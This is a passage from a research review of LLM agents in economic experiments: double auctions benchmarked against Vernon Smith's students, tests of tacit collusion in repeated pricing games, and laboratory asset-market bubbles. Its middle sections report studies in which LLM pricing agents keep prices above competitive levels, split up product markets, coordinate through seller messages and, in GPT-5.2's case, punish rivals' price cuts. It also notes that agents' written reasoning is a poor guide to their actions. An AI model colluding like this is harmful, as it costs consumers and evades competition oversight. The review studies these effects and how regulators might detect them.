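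Prices moved strongly towards equilibrium in eight of the ten markets. In one of the two exceptions, every seller had the same limit of $3.10, which was also the equilibrium price. Sellers would earn nothing by trading at that price, and they held out together for about 20 cents more. When Smith later repeated the design with real money and a bonus of five cents per trade, every trade in the third period was at $3.10. In the other exception, only sellers could make offers. Buyers overpaid at first, then refused high asks, and prices stayed below equilibrium.

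The general result has held up well. *Competitive Market Behavior*, a study of 104 double auctions with more than 1,700 people, found that prices converged to the competitive level after a few trading periods. They typically started too low because buyers were initially more aggressive than sellers.

### Three models in the same market

The table compares Struski and colleagues' September 2026 results with Smith's single session. The LLM figures are averages over ten runs of each model.

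| Traders | Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's students | Trades | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| | α | 11.8 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Trades | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| | α | 27.6 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| | Efficiency | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Trades | 5.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
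| | α | 24.7 | 20.6 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 28.1 |
| | Efficiency | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Trades | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| | α | 20.1 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| | Efficiency | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

None of the three populations converged fully. GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, came closest. Only its prices tightened as the students' did, though in round 5 they were still more than three times as dispersed as the students' prices. Gemini's markets mostly got less efficient with experience. GPT-5.4's prices averaged exactly the competitive price of $2.00 in round 1, but individual prices were typically 40 cents away from it, and traders realized less than half of the available surplus.

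The trade counts help explain the lost surplus. Five well-chosen trades are enough for full efficiency, and GPT-5.4 mini averaged more than five in every round, so its losses came mostly from the wrong agents trading. GPT-5.4 made too few trades, and the wrong agents often made them. It averaged 2.2 trades in round 4, which would have limited efficiency to 64 percent even if the agents with the most to gain had traded, and it reached only 36 percent.

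### One cent at a time

In a typical run, one agent opens with an ambitious offer, and the agents then improve on each other's quotes by one cent at a time until the spread is small enough for one of them to accept the other side's price. Each one-cent improvement gives an agent the best quote and sacrifices almost no profit, but the next agent can beat it by another cent. Closing a $1.00 spread this way takes 100 of the round's 300 turns and produces a single trade.

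The models differed in how wide a spread they would cross. GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until the spread was close to zero, which explains why they traded so little. Gemini agents crossed spreads of about 50 cents on average. Crossing a wide spread gets a trade done, but at whatever price is standing. This may be why Gemini's prices were so scattered and why its agents lost surplus even in the first round, when they made 5.4 trades.

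GPT-5.4 mini behaved differently as a seller than as a buyer. As a seller, it made more than 90 percent of its improvements in one-cent steps and mostly waited for the spread to close. As a buyer, it often declined to bid, but nearly 40 percent of its improvements were larger than 25 cents, and it crossed spreads of about 25 cents on average. Supply and demand in this market are mirror images, so the difference must come from the model. This difference probably also explains why GPT-5.4 mini's average price stayed above $2.00 in every round, falling from $2.33 to $2.13. Human markets usually approach equilibrium from below, so even the most human-like of the three populations reversed the usual bargaining positions of buyers and sellers.

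The opening offer also influenced agents more than it should have, and replies clustered around it. If a seller opens with a high ask, the first buyer can reply with a very low bid, since she can always raise it later. GPT-5.4 agents went further and almost always answered the other side's opening offer with their own limit price, at which they make no profit. An agent that has bid its limit can't improve its offer again, so someone else has to narrow the remaining gap between bids and asks, perhaps one cent at a time.

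Only Gemini's reasoning was available to read. When its agents were about to cross the spread, they used words such as "waiting", "secure" and "guarantee" more often, and words such as "maximize" and "increment" less often. Struski and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its choice. The pattern is consistent with agents that consider profit first and completing a trade only later.

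### The models or the set-up?

Struski and colleagues accept that GPT-5.4 might have traded more if rounds had been longer, but they argue that slowness is itself a failure because a market is inefficient until it reaches equilibrium. This is partly fair, but the 300-turn limit is arbitrary. Smith could not record rejected offers in this session, so nobody knows whether his students needed more or fewer than 300 turns. The limit also can't explain why GPT-5.4 mini traded at the wrong prices, since it made about the right number of trades.

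A more serious problem is that the agents didn't know when the round would end. Their prompt mentioned a cap on orders without giving the number, and nobody called for final offers. Smith's students could watch the clock and heard the final call. Without that information, an agent has no good way to decide when to stop holding out for a better price.

The instructions also differed. Smith told buyers that they would be "entirely willing" to pay their full limit rather than go without, and he told sellers the equivalent. The LLM agents were told only to trade at the best possible price within their limit and maximise profit. A rational profit-maximiser would still have reason to avoid missing a trade, since it would earn nothing, but the LLM agents had to infer this from their prompt. Claude Sonnet 5's bids in a second-price auction changed considerably with the description of the rules, so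 adding one sentence might change these results a lot too. Struski and colleagues did not vary the wording. The obvious next experiment is to run the market again with Smith's sentence and a countdown, which would cost little.

Having only five rounds seems less of a problem. Smith's students also had five, and *Competitive Market Behavior* suggests that people rarely need many more. GPT-5.4 mini might have kept improving with more rounds, but Gemini showed no sign of reaching the competitive price.

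Using a single session as the human benchmark also matters little. Another class would surely have produced a value other than 3.5, but of the ten markets in Smith's paper, only one ended its initial series of periods with an α above GPT-5.4 mini's 11.7. That market ended at 13.2 after just three periods. Supply and demand differed between the markets, so this is a rough check, but it supports the same conclusion.

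Each LLM market also consisted of 22 copies of one model. Smith thought that prices normally fell more easily when sellers differed in attitude, because only a few would resist strongly, and that his identical $3.10 sellers had instead resisted together. Twenty-two agents with the same reluctance to cross a spread may get stuck where a mixed group would not. Putting a few Gemini agents into a GPT-5.4 market would test this.

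The study's main gap is the lack of a scripted baseline. Random traders like Gode and Sunder's wouldn't move their prices one cent at a time, so they might well have beaten all three models here, but this wasn't tested. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) did include random bidders in a simulated market where households trade electricity, along with a simple learning program that tries out prices and favours those that have worked well. The LLM bidders traded more than either in the early episodes because they didn't have to spend time experimenting, which is encouraging, although trading volume doesn't measure efficiency.

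Whether agents reach the competitive price matters for detecting collusion as well as for efficiency, because researchers who treat high prices as a sign of collusion assume that honest agents would have reached that price.

### An earlier replication

Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, had already put ChatGPT-4.0 into the same market. They ran one session of five rounds, with a separate chat for each of the 22 traders. Their program recorded posted prices and matched any bid and ask that crossed, without requiring each new quote to beat the standing one. It sent up to three final calls before closing a round. They concluded that LLMs, unlike people, could not reach equilibrium because the models don't adapt to past results.

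Their data don't support such a strong claim. The session produced the equilibrium number of trades in four of the five rounds, and the average price in the last round was $2.02, almost the same as the students' $2.03. The case for non-convergence depends on the coefficients of convergence, which were 4.17, 20.00, 11.33, 11.83 and 2.67. But these numbers almost exactly match the distance in cents between each round's average price and $2.00, so they appear not to be Smith's measure. In the second round, for example, the average was $2.20 and the coefficient was 20.00. If the coefficients are only this distance, they don't measure how much prices varied within a round, and comparing them with Smith's α is a mistake.

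The remaining evidence comes from one session with one old model, in which average prices varied between $2.02 and $2.20 without a clear trend. GPT-4 made about six trades per round, compared with about three for GPT-5.4. The final calls and the looser matching rule may each be part of the reason, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

### The same traders under other rules

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested the same set of traders under different market rules. Four buyers had values of 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85, so the best outcome was three trades with a total gain of 120. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In Chupilkin's version of the continuous double auction, each agent gets one turn per period, in random order, and can accept a standing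 offer, post one or pass. The table shows efficiency in percent, averaged over ten markets of five periods each.

| Model | Call market | Continuous double auction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2 | 89.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.3 | 80.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 35.2 |

The larger GPT model did better than the smaller one here, so GPT-5.4 mini's success in Smith's market is not evidence that small models trade better in general. Struski and colleagues themselves warned against that conclusion.

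Each agent gets only one turn, so the losses in the continuous auction can't come from agents raising or lowering their offers a cent at a time. Agents asked for larger profit margins there than in the call market, and an agent whose offer wasn't accepted couldn't make another. The usual figures for random traders are therefore a poor benchmark, because those traders can keep drawing new offers. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes that ability from Gode and Sunder's model and finds that refusing losing trades is then no longer enough for an efficient outcome, while learning helps a great deal. In the call market, a script that always offered its limit would score 100 percent, so Gemini's perfect result there required no skill in bargaining.

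Chupilkin also tested a market in which sellers posted prices and buyers could only accept or pass. Buyers got 84 percent of the gains, compared with 14 percent when they posted the prices themselves. Smith's market with seller-only offers also favoured buyers, so the agents resemble people in this respect, although the rules were not identical.

These results complicate Struski and colleagues' idea of market-institution alignment, which is whether LLM agents get the same outcomes from a market as people do. With the same values and costs, Gemini 2.5 Flash would pass in one market and fail badly in the other, so a model can only be called aligned under a precise set of rules. The term "double auction" is not precise enough, because Smith's students called out offers whenever they liked, Struski's agents took random turns under a one-cent minimum step, and Chupilkin's agents had a single turn.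 A strict test of alignment would have people use the same interface as the agents, with the same turns and instructions, and no one has done this for either study.

### When agents know too much

Smith's students reached the competitive price while knowing only their own limits. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, November 2026) found that several strong models did worse with more information. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed offer. A program paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on, and a pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask. Agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost in one version, and every exact value and cost in the other.

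| Model | Gains realised, rankings only | Gains realised, all values known |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

When agents knew the other side's exact value or cost, they asked for better prices. Suppose a buyer values the good at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. If each knows the other's figure, the buyer may bid 45 and the seller may ask 75. Either offer would be profitable if the other side accepted it, but the bid is below the ask, so there is no trade, and with sealed offers neither side can try again.

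Gemini 3.1 Pro's 97 percent in the sealed market is also much higher than the 58 to 83 percent that a preview version of the same model reached in Smith's market. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the sealed market was smaller and the agents had the rankings to guide them. Still, the model evidently can make offers that lead to the right trades when it has to commit to one price. It may have done worse in the continuous auction because it had trouble deciding when to stop waiting.

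## Telling collusion apart from failure to compete

Prices in GPT-5.4 mini's double auctions stayed above the competitive level, although nothing suggests that the sellers were cooperating. A competition authority might suspect collusion if it saw such prices in a real market. High prices in tests of pricing agents are ambiguous in the same way, since the sellers may be holding back from competing or may just be bad at it.

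A price is supracompetitive if it is above the level that competition would produce. Collusion is cooperation between competitors to keep prices high, limit output or share out the market. Collusion is tacit if the firms never make an agreement and instead rely on how each expects the others to react. Competition law targets agreements, so it may not cover tacit collusion.

Researchers disagree about whether high prices alone amount to collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) defines collusion broadly enough to cover any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) also requires enforcement, meaning that a firm that cuts its price can expect its rivals to punish it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses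 on prices because high prices harm consumers whatever the agents' reasoning. Prices are enough to measure harm, but choosing a remedy requires knowing the cause, because breaking up a cartel won't help if the agents have misread their market.

### The repeated pricing game

Most of this research uses a game in which two firms sell similar products that cost $1 per unit to make. Each period, both firms set a price at the same time. In the version that Fish and colleagues use, firm 1 sells

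q₁ = 100 × E₁ / (E₁ + E₂ + 1), where E = e^((2 − p)/0.25)

and p is a firm's price. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. The formula gives these profits for one period:

| Your price | Your profit if your rival charges $1.47 | Your profit if your rival charges $1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $22.3 | $36.8 |
| $1.66 | $19.6 | $41.2 |
| $1.92 | $11.8 | $33.7 |

If one firm charges $1.47, the other can't do better than charging $1.47 too. That price is the equilibrium of a single period and serves as the competitive price. The firms' combined profit is highest when both charge $1.92, the price a monopolist owning both would choose. But either firm could then cut its price to $1.66 and earn $41.2, leaving its rival with about $20.

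When firms set prices repeatedly, a rival can respond to a price cut. Suppose each firm charges $1.92 but would switch to $1.47 for good if the other ever undercut it. A firm that undercuts then gains $7.5 once and loses $11.4 in every later period. A firm that values each period at least 40 percent as much as the one before does better by keeping its price high. If the threat works, neither firm has to carry it out, and an observer sees only two steady prices.

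### GPT-4 sets the prices

Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents play this game for 300 periods. They chose the June 2023 version of GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. The prompt gave each agent its cost, a price ceiling, the last 100 periods of results and notes it had written to itself. The prompt did not describe demand or say that the rival was an AI, and the agents could not exchange messages.

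The researchers compared two prompts, both of which told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The "profitability" prompt added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The "undercutting" prompt instead suggested trying risky or aggressive options and mentioned that a seller who prices below a competitor usually sells more.

Each prompt had 21 runs. In the last 50 periods, the average price with the undercutting prompt was $1.69, about halfway between the two benchmarks. Prices with the profitability prompt were substantially higher, and total profits were close to the maximum. When asked, agents with either prompt always said that a lower price than the competitor's would sell more, so missing information does not explain the difference. In some runs the price exceeded $1.92, which a well-run cartel would avoid because it reduces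 the firms' profits.

Fish and colleagues suspected that the agents were trying to avoid a price war. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned one, but nearly all of these were about avoiding it. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to an early period of a finished run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and asked for a price again. The new prices were 3.9 cents higher on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 3.8 cents, so erasing the notes can't explain both results. The plans therefore affect prices, but the effect is small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and joint-profit prices.

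The evidence that agents punished price cuts is weaker. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower in one period, the agent's next price was about 1 cent lower with the profitability prompt and 0.2 cents lower with the undercutting prompt. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with rewards and punishments. But Tran and Yu calculate that a firm interested only in current profit would respond to the same cut by lowering its own price 3.6 to 4.4 cents, because a cheaper rival makes a high price less profitable. They also found that gpt-oss-20b agents told to ignore future profit lowered their prices by about 2 cents. The pattern can therefore arise without any intention to punish, though agents might still punish a large cut by responding more strongly to it than to ordinary fluctuations.

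### Dividing up the products

Two firms can also collude by each leaving part of the market to the other. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha et al., 2024) tested this with two firms that could each make two products. The firms chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price was $100 minus $0.50 for every unit of it the two firms made. In the main setting, one firm could make the first product for $40 per unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs were reversed.

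In the one-period equilibrium, both firms make both products, and each earns about $1,440. If each firm makes only the product that costs it less to make and limits output to the most profitable level, it earns $1,800. The price rises from about $63 to $70, and consumers lose a third of their surplus (what the products are worth to them minus what they pay).

Lin and colleagues ran the game for 50 rounds with pairs of identical agents that could not communicate, using six models including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers measured how far the agents divided the products between them using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which is 0.5 if two firms split a market equally and 1 if one firm has all of it. In a GPT-4.1 run that they present as typical, the index reached 1 for both products and consumer surplus fell to 73 percent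 of its equilibrium level. Many of the models divided the products, but only a few also limited output enough to hurt consumers.

Agents never returned to a product they had given up, and Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents expected retaliation. But returning would have added only $200 to a profit of $1,800 in the first round, so an agent that had settled into a routine might not have noticed the opportunity. A firm that isn't colluding also has reason to specialise in the product it makes more cheaply.

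These explanations are less convincing when costs are almost equal. GPT-4.1 agents also divided the products when the costs were $49 and $50, where re-entering would have added about $300 to a profit of $1,300. The researchers did not test for fear of retaliation, which would have required making one firm re-enter and seeing how the other reacted.

### Sellers who can exchange messages

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let sellers talk to each other. Five buyers each valued a unit at $100, and five sellers each had a cost of $80. In each of 30 rounds, every agent could trade one unit, and a program matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set the price at the midpoint between them. The main comparison used GPT-4.1 for all agents and had ten sessions with messages between sellers and ten without. The prompt did not suggest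 using the messages to collude.

| Average per session (95% interval) | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Trade price | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) |
| Sellers' total profit | $451 (381–521) | $613 (385–919) |

Sellers who could send messages asked for higher prices, and their asks became more alike over time. Without messages, sellers stopped asking for more than $90 after about ten rounds. A language model that scored the sellers' private plans also found more signs of coordination when they could communicate. The agents and the market were the same in both cases, so a tester can measure the effect of the messages without knowing what a perfectly competitive agent would do.

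But the sellers with messages made less money on average. Dividing total profit by average profit per trade suggests they made roughly 43 of 150 possible trades, compared with about 80 without messages. They tried to coordinate, but they seem to have lost many sales by asking too much. The ranges in the table overlap, so the differences in trade price and profit could be due to chance.

The benchmark is also questionable. Agrawal and colleagues call prices above $90 supracompetitive, but $90 is only the midpoint of the range that balances supply and demand. At any price between $80 and $100, five buyers want to buy and five sellers want to sell. At the average price of $90.52, sellers got slightly more than half the gains from each trade, which they could also have achieved by bargaining well on their own.

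### The missing competitive benchmark

High prices are evidence of collusion only if agents that don't collude would reach the competitive price, and Struski and colleagues point out that LLM traders often fail to reach it even without colluding. They raise the same doubt about small price steps. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that sellers who lower their asks by one cent during a standstill may be signalling a wish to cooperate, but in Struski's markets, agents on both sides routinely competed, though slowly, by improving on rivals' offers by one cent.

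The pricing game has more extreme examples. In Tran and Yu's tests, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, charged about $7.40 when the price that maximizes joint profit was $1.92. It earned only 13 percent of the competitive profit, yet a measure based on price alone would count this as highly successful collusion.

A larger model, Qwen3-8B, charged about $2.31. When Tran and Yu multiplied all costs and prices by ten, which changes the units but not the best strategy, the model charged the equivalent of $1.92, exactly the price that maximizes joint profit. A researcher who had run only that version might have concluded that the agents were colluding perfectly.

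Even simple algorithms can keep prices high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most pairs ended up with prices near cost, though many needed hundreds of thousands of periods to get there. The clearest exception was UCB, an algorithm that favours prices that have earned high profits or that it has rarely tried. Two copies of UCB kept prices close to the ceiling, although each learned only from its own profits. Bichler and colleagues don't call their results "collusion" because of the word's legal meaning.

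### Agents with no reason to collude

A good control is an agent whose objective covers only the current period. It has nothing to gain from cooperating, so it should charge the competitive price. If it charges more, it is failing to compete rather than colluding.

Keppo and colleagues tested this with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Two agents with a short-sighted goal charged roughly the competitive price, while two with a long-term goal charged 22 percent more. A long-term agent paired with a short-sighted one ended up 10 percent above the competitive price. The agents were therefore able to compete, and the long-term goal raised their prices. This comparison is better evidence of tacit collusion than a high price alone.

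The control works only if the instruction is strong enough. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price stayed at $1.69, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often than with the undercutting prompt.

The control also does not show that agents would punish a price cut. An instruction to think about the long term may only make an agent reluctant to lower its price, whatever its rival does. Keppo and colleagues note that their long-term agents wrote about avoiding price wars, but do not claim to have identified the mechanism.

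### Forcing a firm to cut its price

Tran and Yu test for punishment directly. They copy a market in the middle of a run, force one firm in the copy to lower its price for one period, and let both versions continue with the same random seeds. Suppose both firms charge $1.80 and the researchers lower one firm's price to $1.62 in the copy. If its rival then charges $1.62 in the copy and $1.80 in the original, it has fully matched the cut. The response counts as punishment only if it is larger than a firm interested only in current profit would make, and if the cut doesn't raise the profit of the firm forced to make it.

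The test was checked on agents known to punish price cuts. Qwen3-8B agents instructed to punish price cuts responded strongly enough to make the cut unprofitable. So did pairs of Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error how much each price earns in each situation. Earlier research had found that such pairs punish price cuts.

An experiment with scripted rivals shows why the test is necessary. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat choices that earn more profit. They trained one version against a script that copied the agent's last price, and another against a script that kept undercutting the joint-profit price unless the agent started a costly price war. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows the first training run of each kind, with profits and gains as multiples of one period's competitive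 profit.

| Script used in training | Price | Profit | Share of a 10% cut that the rival matched | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the last price | $2.00 | 1.50 | 0% | +0.39 |
| Keeps undercutting | $2.00 | 1.49 | 100% | −0.18 |

The two pairs have the same price and almost the same profit, but only the agents trained against the undercutting script made a price cut unprofitable. The agents in the other pair had learned to avoid price cuts that might be punished, but not to punish cuts themselves, so either could have undercut the other without retaliation. Even the enforcement in the first pair was fragile, since it appeared in only four of nine training runs and small cuts were still profitable.

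Of the nine models that Tran and Yu tested in the pricing game without extra training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. When a rival cut its price by 10 percent, GPT-5.2 matched the full cut, whereas a firm interested only in current profit would have matched 37 percent of it. But only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was 14 percent above the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents' writing was a poor guide to their behaviour, since other models also wrote about price wars and retaliation, in up to 16 percent of responses, but never retaliated.

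The test would wrongly classify as harmless an agent that punishes only repeated price cuts. Tran and Yu did not test Claude or Gemini models, and they stopped the GPT-5.2 sessions after at most 150 periods, when prices in two of them were still falling.

### Newer models and rules against collusion

Newer models have partly reproduced the high prices that Fish and colleagues found with GPT-4. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profitability prompt with GPT-5.2 and got an average price of $1.79. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated both prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profitability prompt again produced higher prices, but the undercutting prompt produced average prices below the competitive level.

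The evidence for punishment held up less well. GPT-4 agents had responded more to their rival's last price under the profitability prompt than under the undercutting prompt, and Fish and colleagues saw this as a sign that punishment kept prices high. Garra found the opposite. For each 10-cent change in the rival's last price, agents changed their own by 0.8 cents under the profitability prompt and 1.7 cents under the undercutting prompt.

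Garra also tried three ways of bringing prices down. The first warned agents in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second deducted expected damages from a firm's profit when prices stayed above the competitive level, without telling the agents why. The last added a third seller that picked random prices around $1.47, which lowered the competitive price to $1.38. The table shows average prices over seven runs for each prompt.

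| Intervention | Profitability prompt | Undercutting prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 | $1.47 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 | $1.47 |
| Damages | $1.51 | $1.43 | $1.47 |
| Third seller | $1.33 | $1.29 | $1.38 |

Damages worked better than a warning when agents had the profitability prompt, though in only seven runs. Their success doesn't show that the agents had been colluding, because damages make a high price less profitable even for a firm that ignores its rival. Similarly, adding a third seller takes customers even from firms that are merely bad at pricing. This helps a regulator, who could use either measure without first proving why prices are high.

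Instructions and oversight have had mixed results in other studies. GPT-5-mini responded when Keppo and colleagues told it to avoid collusion. Agrawal and colleagues found that oversight lowered trade prices, but not when the prompt also pressed sellers to protect their profit margins.

The agents' prices also depend on the technical set-up. Bichler and colleagues found that LLM agents kept prices high when they set a price every period and saw their rival's full price history. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits, and chose probabilities for each price every 25 periods, moved towards the competitive price when playing against copies of themselves. An authority that examined only the model and the prompt would miss this difference.

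Keppo and colleagues suggest encouraging competitors to use different kinds of pricing software. When they paired a long-term LLM agent with a Q-learning agent, prices were only 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level, compared with 22 percent for two LLM agents. Pairing a larger LLM with a smaller one did little to lower prices, which were still 21 percent above the competitive level, with the larger model setting the price and the smaller one following.

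## Asset markets and price bubbles

In Smith's double auctions, a buyer redeemed the good straight away for a fixed amount and had no reason to pay more than that. The owner of a share can resell it, so someone who thinks a share is worth 14 may still pay 20 if they expect to sell it for 25. In a laboratory asset market, participants hold cash and shares over many periods, and each can both buy and sell.

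### Fundamental value

The fundamental value of a share is what its future payments are worth today, ignoring resale. The experimenter sets those payments, so they can calculate this value. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 each period with equal probability, which averages 0.7. Cash earns 5 percent interest. After period 30, the experimenter buys back every share for 14.

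At the start of the last period, a share will bring in 14.7 on average, from the buy-back of 14 and one dividend averaging 0.7. Cash of 14 will also grow to 14.7 at 5% interest, so the share is worth 14. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so the fundamental value is 14 throughout. A quicker way to find it is to divide the average dividend by the interest rate, which gives 0.7/0.05 = 14.

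At a price of 28, the dividend yields only 2.5 percent, half of what cash earns. Buying then makes sense only for someone who expects to resell at a higher price, and whoever holds the share at the end gets 14. A bubble is a large and lasting rise of the price above fundamental value, which is 14 here. Researchers use different thresholds for what counts as a bubble, so comparing the size of the gap between price and value is safer. Henning and colleagues measure this gap with the mean squared error, the average of (price − 14)², which would be 16 if the price were always 18.

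### People and six models in the same market

Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams found in 1988 that people trading shares that pay dividends produce bubbles and crashes even when everyone knows the possible dividends. According to Ouyang and Sui's *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), prices in those markets tended to rise after periods in which bids outnumbered offers, and bids thinned before prices fell. In the standard version of the experiment, nobody buys the shares back, so their value declines with every dividend paid. Bubbles also form when the value is constant, so confusion about the declining value can't be their only cause. Henning and colleagues ran 19 constant-value markets with 342 people, and the price averaged 31 and reached 102.

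They then ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market. Agents submitted buy and sell orders every period, and a program chose the single price at which the most shares would change hands. The instructions closely followed those given to people. But people had 20 seconds to enter their orders and chose between lotteries after each round, while the agents had no time limit and could leave themselves written plans and lessons for later. These differences may have widened the gap between the human and agent results.

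| Traders | Mean squared error | Price pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | Close to 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | Close to 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | Below 14, then recovers |
| Mistral Large | 5.7 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 17.3 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 | Steady rise, no crash |
| People (average price path) | 429.8 | Bubble and crash |

The error reported for GPT-3.5 is inconsistent with the paper's other statistics. According to those, its prices ranged from 14 to 20, with an average of 16.5 and a standard deviation of 0.9, which implies an error of about 7. If the error is about 7, Grok-2 strayed furthest from fundamental value. Either way, every model stayed far closer to fundamental value than people did. Henning and colleagues conclude that LLM markets should not replace human ones, even in pilot studies.

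The result is less stable than it looks, even for the same models. Ouyang and Sui ran a close variant with 20 periods and 14 models. The prompt stated that a share was always worth exactly 14, so the agents didn't need to work out its value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had a squared error of 18.5 and GPT-4o had 27.6, which means their prices were typically 4 or 5 units from 14 instead of less than 1. The errors of GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 70B exceeded 100. When prices were above 14, the agents' notes more often described buying an overvalued share to resell it.

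Instructions also changed the size of the bubbles. The average price appears to have been about 17 with the standard prompt, 22 when Ouyang and Sui encouraged agents to ride a bubble, and 15 when they discouraged it. Evidence on whether agents copy others is mixed too. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites Federal Reserve experiments in which LLM agents followed the crowd less than people did, and a study in which models copied the analysts' ratings given in their prompts.

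### Mixing the models

Henning and colleagues also put four copies of each of the six models into one market. Prices stayed near 14 in two of the three markets, and the third had a clear bubble, though its peak was lower than the average peak in human markets. Final portfolios averaged between 669 and 690 units, depending on the model. An agent that never traded would have ended with about 674 on average, from interest, dividends and the buy-back. So no model gained much from trading, and the ranking of models by profit means little.

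Ouyang and Sui tested pairs of models together, with 12 copies of each model. Several pairs produced errors between those of the two models alone, as expected if the steadier model dampened the other. But in some pairs, prices strayed about as far as they did with the more bubble-prone model alone. Three runs of one mixture and a set of pairs are not enough to show what determines the outcome.

### Positive and negative feedback

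Another kind of experiment removes trading altogether. Participants only forecast the price, and a formula turns their average forecast into the actual price, as if investors had traded on their advice. This isolates expectations, because nobody can lose money through a badly placed order. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, used two formulas from an earlier human experiment, where F is the average forecast of six participants:

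Positive feedback: price = (20/21) × (F + 3)

Negative feedback: price = (20/21) × (123 − F)

In a market with positive feedback, high forecasts raise the price, as when investors buy a share because they expect it to go up. In a market with negative feedback, high forecasts lower the price, as when farmers who expect a high price plant more and increase the supply. In both markets, a forecast of 60 produces a price of 60, plus a small random amount.

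Suppose everyone forecasts 80, which is 20 units from the equilibrium. With negative feedback, the price is about 41, and everyone can see that they were wrong. With positive feedback, the price is about 79. Participants earn 1,300 points for a perfect forecast, less 1,300/49 times the squared error, so with positive feedback they still earn 1,276 points and can learn almost nothing from their earnings about how far they are from the equilibrium.

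Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran both markets for 50 periods with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in spring 2024. With negative feedback, prices reached 60 within about 10 periods in the human markets, 10 to 15 with GPT-4 and about 25 with GPT-3.5. With positive feedback, prices in the human markets swung widely and often did not settle. GPT-3.5's prices made larger, slower swings, while GPT-4's quickly settled slightly above 60. The models reproduced the main difference between the two markets found with people, at least when agents could see their last three answers. When GPT-4 agents saw only their last answer, prices did not converge in either market.

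The researchers also estimated how strongly each forecaster followed trends. With positive feedback, people on average added 0.67 of the latest price change to their forecast. GPT-4's figure was similar and GPT-3.5's was higher. With negative feedback, people and models mostly ignored trends. But people's strategies varied more than the models' did. In one GPT-3.5 market, the bubble seems to have ended by chance when an agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, despite writing that the price would rise further. This stopped the rise and eventually led the other agents to turn pessimistic.

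### Fifteen models and a price limit of 1,000

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) uses a market that is more prone to bubbles. The price is (F + 3)/1.05, the same as the positive-feedback formula, but F is now the forecast for the next period. Participants make this forecast before seeing the current price, so they have to look two periods ahead. With an average dividend of 3 and an interest rate of 5 percent, the fundamental value is 60.

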